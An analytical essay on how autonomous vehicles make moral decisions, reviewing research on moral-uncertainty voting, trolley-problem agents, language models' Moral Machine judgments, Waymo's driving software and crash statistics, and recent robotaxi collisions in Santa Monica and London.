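A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right could install several and give each a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The simplest method multiplies each theory's score for an action by that theory's credence and adds the results, but moral theories have no common unit for these scores.

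Suppose a tram will hit five people unless someone diverts it towards one. A utilitarian scores staying at −5 and diverting at −1, while a deontologist scores staying at 0 and diverting at −1. The weighted sum is higher for diverting as long as the credence in deontology is below 80 per cent. If the designer had written −10 instead of −1 for the deontologist's objection, the threshold would be about 29 per cent, although the deontologist would still rank the options the same way.

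Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, developed two voting systems to avoid this problem. In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes for or against actions, and its votes are scaled by its credence. The system doesn't respond when the stakes rise for one theory alone, and it can't choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. Variance voting divides each theory's preferences by their typical spread across situations, so bigger numbers don't give a theory more influence, but its vote still grows when more is at stake than usual. Ecoffet and Lehman also trained their agents under many credences, so that a designer could change the credences later without retraining.

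In *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Thapa, Griffith and Rathore based an agent's credences in utilitarianism and deontology on people's choices in the Moral Machine. They counted swerving to save the larger group as utilitarian and staying on course as deontological, then used the Bradley-Terry model to calculate the credences. The agent learned in a small grid world with a trolley and a switch. With one person on the side track, the agent using variance voting diverted the trolley when three or more people were on the main track, but not when there were two. With randomly chosen credences, it did nothing in many more cases.

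Thapa and colleagues judged the agent by whether its choices resembled people's, and they did. That result was almost guaranteed, since the credences already record which option most visitors preferred. It is also doubtful that the credences measure belief in a theory. The researchers calculated a separate credence for each pair of group sizes, but whether utilitarianism is true can't depend on whether three or five people are on the track.

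*Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) added justice as a third theory alongside deontology and utilitarianism. The agent also learned in trolley grid worlds, including one with a person crossing illegally on the side track and another with an animal there. The researchers set the moral weights themselves instead of taking them from a survey. For example, pushing someone in front of the trolley has a weight of −4 under deontology and −2 under justice. Their utilitarian theory gives every kind of harm a weight of −1, apparently including harm to an animal, which conflicts with the German rule that human life comes first.

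The justice weights add a penalty for harming someone who is obeying the law. If they applied once per person in the worked emergency, hitting A and B would score −2. Hitting C would score −3, losing one point each for harming a human, harming a law-abiding person and causing the harm by swerving. Under these weights, the car would therefore hit the two pedestrians rather than the bystander. If a third person were crossing against the signal, the two options would tie at −3.

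Pradhan and colleagues prefer variance voting because it responded to the number of people in danger, while Nash voting largely didn't. They judged this from plots of the agent's choices at different credences, without an accuracy score or a comparison with human answers. The work may still be used in real vehicles. In a patent application published in May 2026, Rathore and Griffith (2026) describe an agent trained on human moral judgments that directly controls a car's steering or braking.

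### A driver with Confucian examples

A language model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, so a designer can try to guide it with examples instead of retraining it. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with Confucian thought in *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*. A language model extracted keywords from 131 classical texts, and the researchers condensed the keywords into ten principles, such as benevolence, propriety and moderation. The model then applied these principles to 135 simulated motorway scenes, writing out its reasoning and an action for each. One of the researchers, who has a doctorate in Chinese philosophy, reviewed and corrected the results.

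At each step of a drive, the system finds the three stored scenes with the most similar traffic and adds them to the prompt of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an unmodified language model. While driving, the model uses these modern examples and their attached Confucian explanations, not the classics themselves.

A drive was successful if the car completed 30 decisions on a simulated motorway without a collision. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 200 drives that were successful.

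| Guidance for the model | Lightest traffic | Medium traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian cases | 93.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Same scenes without philosophy | 85.5 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Cases with traffic-safety rules | 88.0 | 72.0 | 44.0 |
| Scenes without philosophy, plus an instruction to drive conservatively | 93.0 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| No cases | 84.0 | 70.0 | 57.0 |

The Confucian cases added 5 to 9 percentage points compared with the same scenes without philosophy, and the car drove somewhat more slowly. Slower driving alone doesn't explain the gain, because the conservative car was much slower still and crashed more often in medium and dense traffic. But in the densest traffic, cases with safety rules did worse than no cases. The results evidently depend a lot on how the examples are written, so it is hard to credit Confucian ethics in particular with the gain.

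The tests measured whether the car avoided crashes, which a utilitarian, a Confucian and a selfish passenger would all want, and none was designed as a moral dilemma. Bi and colleagues also used an outside scoring tool to rate 40 of the car's decisions for Confucian values, and they averaged 4.40 out of 5. The prompt had told the model to weave philosophical wisdom into its reasoning, so the score may partly reflect vocabulary. In one published example, the car stays in its lane because the gap ahead is ample and the next lane is blocked, as a driver with no interest in Confucius would have done, but it also cites wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence.

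Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KnowVal*, trained a value model that rates each possible path from −1 to 1 on how well it follows relevant traffic laws, defensive-driving advice and moral norms, such as slowing down at a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians. The researchers call their 160,000 training examples a human-preference dataset, but another AI model produced the initial scores, and people then corrected obvious errors. The people who wrote that model's instructions therefore also shaped the values. For example, the instructions assign a full score of 1 when a rule is irrelevant to the scene, whereas the paper describes 0 as the score for irrelevance. The finished system reduced collisions on standard driving tests, but these tests don't check whether the car splashes pedestrians.

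### What language models choose

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of language models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two groups. The groups varied in size, age, gender, fitness and social status. The researchers measured how often the models saved the larger group, and used another language model to sort the stated reasons into 16 types, half consequentialist and half deontological. They did not train a car, and they had no correct answers to score the models against.

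The order of the questions changed both the choices and the reasons. Models that reasoned before deciding saved 79 per cent of the extra lives they could have saved, compared with 64 per cent for models that decided first and explained afterwards. Explanations given afterwards were more consequentialist, averaging 0.23 on the paper's scale from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist), compared with 0.05 for reasoning given beforehand. The paper describes the reasoning given beforehand as mainly deontological, although an average of 0.05 is an almost even split.

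Models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size, and more deontological ones when the groups were equal. But the type of reason was a poor guide to the choice. Models that often cited the equal value of all lives, which counts as deontological here, also tended to save the larger group. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer. An explanation generated by a car after a crash could therefore be more utilitarian than the process that led to its choice.

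Further training on preferences made the four models the researchers tested more likely to save the larger group. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, human feedback apparently had the opposite effect. The two results involve different software and different raters, but together they make it hard to claim that human feedback inherently makes machines less likely to save the most lives.

Another line of research scores language models by how closely their choices match those of the Moral Machine's visitors. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that four early models' preferences were broadly similar to people's but often more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models and found relatively close agreement with people for proprietary models and for open models with more than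 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. However, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes models' moral decisions as brittle and inconsistent.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model versions and measured how far each one was from average human preferences on nine features, such as age and legality. The distance fell by about 21 per cent with each tenfold increase in model size, so halving it would take a model roughly a thousand times as large. Models that reasoned at length were also closer to human preferences, especially the smaller ones.

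Takemoto calls this closeness "alignment", but it measures only agreement with the crowd. The crowd preferred to save high-status people, so a model that started treating executives and homeless people equally would move further from the human average and score worse.

### Copying the public or copying the designer

The argument for training a car on human moral judgments is that a written rule such as "minimise casualties" leaves out much of what people care about, including duties and context. The standard objection is that the car will also learn people's biases. Mbrice and colleagues point to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing. But many deontologists think that doing harm really is worse than allowing it, so an experiment that grades people against a utilitarian label can show that they aren't utilitarians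 without showing that they are mistaken.

A car trained on the Moral Machine's raw choices would learn some preferences that are much harder to defend. It would favour high-status people, and it would weigh lives by age, which German law forbids. Engineers could remove age and status from the data, but they would then be choosing which of the public's preferences to follow.

Programming a moral theory directly into a car avoids the raters' biases but relies on the designer's interpretation of the theory. Under Mbrice and colleagues' Kantian label, the car must always stay on course. Millan Blanquel's Kantian car steered into a lorry to avoid hitting a pedestrian. *The Ethical Decision Head* also contains a second Kantian rule, an optional 100-point penalty for swerving into a pedestrian, which would allow the car to swerve into a wall. Buyers told only that a car was "Kantian" wouldn't know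 which of these behaviors to expect.

Designers also make many of the decisions when the public supplies the weights. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) asked 89 Dutch university students to choose between possible outcomes of a car's decision 24 times each. They then fitted a statistical model that weighted six factors: physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, legality, environmental harm and whether the victim had already had the chance of a full life. The model predicted 63.8 per cent of the students' choices. Each question offered two actions and a status quo option, so random guessing would have predicted about a third of them.

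The students determined the weights, but the researchers chose the factors, partly based on earlier participants' ratings. No question set a minor injury against a death, because the researchers expected people to always avoid the worse physical harm and ignore everything else. This made the other weights easier to estimate, but the students never had to say how much extra risk of a minor injury would justify a lower risk of death, a trade-off that a planner makes constantly.

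An inspector can read written weights, such as those in the Munich planner. The preferences inside a reward model are harder to find, but an inspector could give it pairs of scenarios that differ only in a pedestrian's age and check whether the scores change. The same kind of test, using mirror images of a crash, might have caught the missing left turns in *The Ethical Decision Head*. If the reward model scored the two versions differently, the cause would almost certainly be a training fault rather than anyone's moral view.

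## Robotaxis in service

Robotaxis also learn much of their driving from data, though their makers reveal less about the training than academic researchers do. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. Its cars are a good test of whether the debate about selfish and utilitarian driving describes how any real cars drive.

### How a Waymo picks its path

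Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes software with three main learned parts. One neural network combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to locate objects around the car. Another, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car. Waymo trains the driving software in simulation with reinforcement learning. The full-size networks are too big for a car's computer, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

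According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate validation layer checks each path the network proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. The limits are fixed, but the layer is "AI-based", so learned software helps enforce the rules. The vision-language model probably contributes little in an emergency, because such models are too slow for real-time control.

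Waymo contrasts this design with rivals' "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into steering. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

The arrangement resembles *Mosaic*, the research system that brakes hard in a straight line if every path fails its check. Waymo's cars may do the same in a dilemma, but the company doesn't describe a fallback in either post.

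Neither post contains a policy on whom to protect. The rewards and penalties used in training must assign relative weights to hitting a cyclist, hitting a wall and injuring a passenger, even if those weights are equal. Waymo doesn't give these weights. In the example emergency, the traffic-law check would probably rule out driving onto the pavement, but readers can't tell from the posts whether the car would then brake or hit the barrier.

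Companies have been more open about animals. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) quotes David Margines, a Waymo product director, as saying that the car avoids large animals mainly to reduce the risk of injury to people. For chipmunks and birds, it takes into account that braking or swerving can itself be dangerous. Mobileye's chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, told Berk that cars should treat everyone equally, whoever owns the car or rides in it. This principle rules out a selfish car but is compatible with both a utilitarian and a Rawlsian one.

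### What the crash figures show

In its safety data, Waymo compares its crashes with those an average human driver would have had over the same distance on similar streets. The table covers crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
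| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than the human benchmark, about 3 compared with about 58. The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo raised the benchmark for injury crashes to include the 32 per cent that go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

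A peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers the first 56.7 million miles and found similar reductions of 92 per cent for pedestrians and 82 per cent each for cyclists and motorcyclists. The paper extends Waymo's own research, so it isn't independent, but the company lists the public crash reports it used so that others can repeat the analysis.

Some critics think it is too early to call robotaxis safer than human drivers. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, says we don't know whether they are. Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the American death rate for 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the total distance Waymo's cars have driven, and the actual number could easily be one or six by chance.

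Results from American cities may not carry over to other places either. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly was unconvinced that they would apply to London's complex road network. It also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when the cars arrived there and who questioned the operators' safety claims. These are good reasons to withhold judgment about deaths and London. They are weaker reasons to doubt the fall in injuries in the cities where Waymo already operates, because the benchmark would have to be several times too high to account for it.

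### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, published a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger and was driving past five cars queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car, hurried through the gap in front of it and entered the Waymo's lane. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records.

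The car could brake, steer left towards the queue or steer right towards the kerb, where the girl was heading. Braking made the impact less severe and, as far as the NTSB's account shows, endangered nobody else. Utilitarian and Rawlsian cars would therefore both have braked. A selfish car had no passenger to protect, but braking would have limited the damage to its bodywork.

The girl's own conduct wouldn't have changed this. Police told the Santa Monica Daily Press that she had apparently crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, so the Munich planner might have discounted her risk. But the discount would have mattered only if another option were better for someone else, and no one else stood to benefit. Steering slightly left might have let the car pass behind her. To choose that path, the software would have needed confident predictions that she would keep running and that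 there was room beside the queue, which no moral theory can supply.

The car's speed before she appeared mattered more. Waymo said that the car had slowed to 6 miles per hour by the time it hit her, TechSpot reports. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance. Here it fell by

17² − 6² = 253

so the car would have stopped before reaching her from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 miles per hour. This assumes that it started braking at the same place and braked equally hard. A 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. If the car had kept to 15, it would probably not have touched her, and the trip would have taken less than two seconds longer for every 100 metres. On the other hand, the limit at the crash site was 25. From that speed, the same braking would have led to an impact at about 19 miles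 per hour.

Waymo also said that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 miles per hour. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 miles per hour. Waymo (2022) had introduced the model as an ideal driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), which uses the same model, distinguishes between avoiding a dangerous situation and responding once one has begun. Waymo's comparison concerns only the response, so it can't show whether a careful driver would have approached the queue more slowly.

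In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. That question concerns the driving before the crash, so a framework that applies only once a crash is unavoidable can't help answer it. A planner that counts risk in ordinary driving could have slowed the car beforehand if its engineers had given enough weight to the chance that a child was hidden behind the queue.

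### A motorcycle in London

On 27 June 2026, a Waymo pulled out of a line of traffic on the Old Kent Road in London to turn right and collided with an oncoming motorcycle. The motorcyclist stood up straight away and declined an ambulance. Waymo told the writer James O'Malley that an employee had been driving the car manually. O'Malley (2026), in the newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, adds that the software had been driving until the car stopped in traffic, when the employee took over. A photograph spread online, and many people took it as proof that driverless cars are dangerous.

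If that account is right, the collision is not evidence about any algorithm, selfish or otherwise. The account rests mainly on the company's word, so regulators have reason to require a record of who or what was driving. The choice was also an ordinary one, because the driver could have waited for the motorcycle to pass, which would have been better for everyone under any of the moral theories.

### The engineers' objection

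Neither collision looks much like a trolley problem, and many engineers expect the same of nearly all crashes. In August 2026 David Twohig, who had worked for Waymo, called the dilemma a myth. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) summarises the argument as saying that, in theory, an AV could never face an accident it can't prevent. A 2016 Techdirt headline, *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up*, made much the same point. An essay on Robohub criticised the question of whom to kill as a distraction, and complained that one influential working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation.

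Twohig's version is too strong. In Santa Monica, once the girl had run out, the car could not avoid her, at least by braking from 17 miles per hour. To always be able to stop for someone emerging from behind a parked car, an AV would have to drive very slowly on most city streets. But an unavoidable crash is not necessarily a dilemma. In this case, one option was clearly better than the others, and the car took it. This fits the more modest claim that a car will rarely have to choose between victims.

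Such choices can be rare per mile and still happen often each year if AVs drive enough miles. Waymo's cars have about one injury crash every 1.5 million miles. If one in a hundred of these crashes involved a real choice between victims, a figure invented for illustration, the cars would face one dilemma every 150 million miles. That is about one every nine months at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo has reported driving. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, judging by the death toll and death rate that Defant gives. If AVs with the same record drove all of those miles, they would face about 22,000 dilemmas a year, or about 220 if only one injury crash in ten thousand involved such a choice.

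Most of those cases would involve minor injuries, and better braking or slower driving would prevent many of them. The objection is therefore a good argument for putting more effort into preventing crashes than into ranking victims, but it doesn't show that companies can do without a policy for the remaining cases.

### Small shifts over millions of miles

In another reply, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan accepted that dilemmas are rare but argued in 2019 that small adjustments in ordinary driving add up to a "statistical" trolley problem. As with the patent on lane position that Goodall discussed, the effect appears only over many miles, in how many cyclists and how many passengers die. They compared this to fitting bull bars, metal frames on the front of a car that protect the vehicle but make a collision worse for a pedestrian. Someone who buys bull bars shifts harm from one group to another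 without ever choosing a victim.

In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear collisions make up about 48 per cent of its cars' injury crashes, compared with about 17 per cent in the human benchmark. This may be partly because the cars brake readily and people behind them don't expect it. In one crash report filed with NHTSA, a Waymo moved off at a green light and then braked in the intersection, and a motorcyclist following close behind ran into it. In another, a Waymo slowed to a stop for a pedestrian and a motorcycle, and the motorcycle hit its side. A car that stops for every possible hazard protects the people in front of it partly by relying on the people around it to react.

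Front-to-rear injury crashes still fell by almost half, so the data don't show that drivers behind a Waymo are worse off than they would be behind a human. Those drivers gained less than pedestrians did, and whether that is unfair depends on the framework. A utilitarian would look only at the total and welcome any further change that reduced it. A Rawlsian would care more about whoever still faces the greatest risk, but the table doesn't show who that is, because it counts crashes rather than each person's risk.

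Crash statistics are also too coarse to reveal most shifts of this kind. Waymo's cars had nine injury crashes with cyclists in 271 million miles. If engineers let the cars pass cyclists slightly closer and the number rose to 12 over the next 271 million miles, three more people would have been hurt, but nobody could confidently distinguish the increase from chance. To detect the change, an outsider would need the company's records of passing distances and near misses, or access to the software.

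### Passing a cyclist

Himmelreich argued in 2018 that ethicists should pay more attention to mundane situations, such as approaching a crosswalk with limited visibility or turning left across oncoming traffic. A human driver handles each situation as it comes, but a company has to set the balance between speed and safety once for all its cars, so a setting that leans slightly toward speed applies on every street where they drive.

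Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about a case in which an AV taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty for the moment, but solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and there is no safe place to pass in view.

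The moral frameworks disagree here more than they did in Santa Monica. A selfish car might squeeze past within its lane, since hitting a bicycle is unlikely to hurt the passenger. A utilitarian car would probably cross the lines if it could see far enough ahead, because a wide pass is safer for the cyclist than a close one and faster for the passenger than waiting. A car that treats traffic law as an absolute constraint would stay behind, perhaps for several minutes, while the drivers behind it grew impatient.

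The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law. Suryana and colleagues propose that an AV may depart from a rule, within limits, when following it strictly would undermine something more important. Twelve of the 18 experts were academics, and the researchers recruited the group through their own contacts and referrals, so the answers may not reflect what the public or the industry thinks. Putting safety first also doesn't settle whose safety comes first, since crossing the lines protects the cyclist at some risk to the passenger and to anyone coming round the next bend.

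One proposed answer is for AVs to do what people already expect of drivers. A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) argues that the existing social contract around driving should apply to AVs, and that this would essentially solve the trolley problem. This works well where the contract is clear, as it is about stopping for a child. In the cyclist case, the written law conflicts with many drivers' habits, so somebody still has to choose which the car should follow.

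Where a robotaxi stops can also shift risk. *Safety of driverless taxis on London's "infamously complex, congested, and contested streets"*, from road.cc, describes a lawsuit by Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist who suffered a brain injury in a San Francisco crash. Hanki alleges that Waymo's system for warning passengers before they open a door had failed, and that a Waymo was illegally blocking the bike path. A court would have to establish what happened. But a company that lets its cars stop in bike lanes saves its passengers a short walk and puts cyclists in more danger, even if it never programs a car to prefer one life to another.

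### A test of common sense

De Freitas and colleagues proposed in 2021 that regulators test AVs for common sense instead of posing driverless dilemmas, which force a choice between deaths. Ordinary driving tests cover only a few situations because examiners presume that a human who passes will behave sensibly in new ones. De Freitas and colleagues think examiners can't yet presume this of an AV. They would still use difficult scenarios to find out how a driver behaves, but would make the scenarios realistic and include them in testing on the rules of the road.

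The reported failures of robotaxis suggest such tests would be useful. The London Assembly heard about hesitant cars, unexpected manoeuvres and disjointed encounters with emergency services. Neither a selfish nor a utilitarian rule would fix these problems, because a car that misinterprets a fire crew's signals will wrongly predict the consequences of its actions, whatever it is designed to minimise.

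A test still needs a pass mark. An examiner could recreate the street in Santa Monica, with its queue of cars and its children, and see whether the AV slows down. Almost everyone would agree that it should, but they might disagree about whether 17 miles per hour was slow enough. The examiner would have to decide how much to delay every passenger to reduce a small risk to children, even though there is usually no child there.
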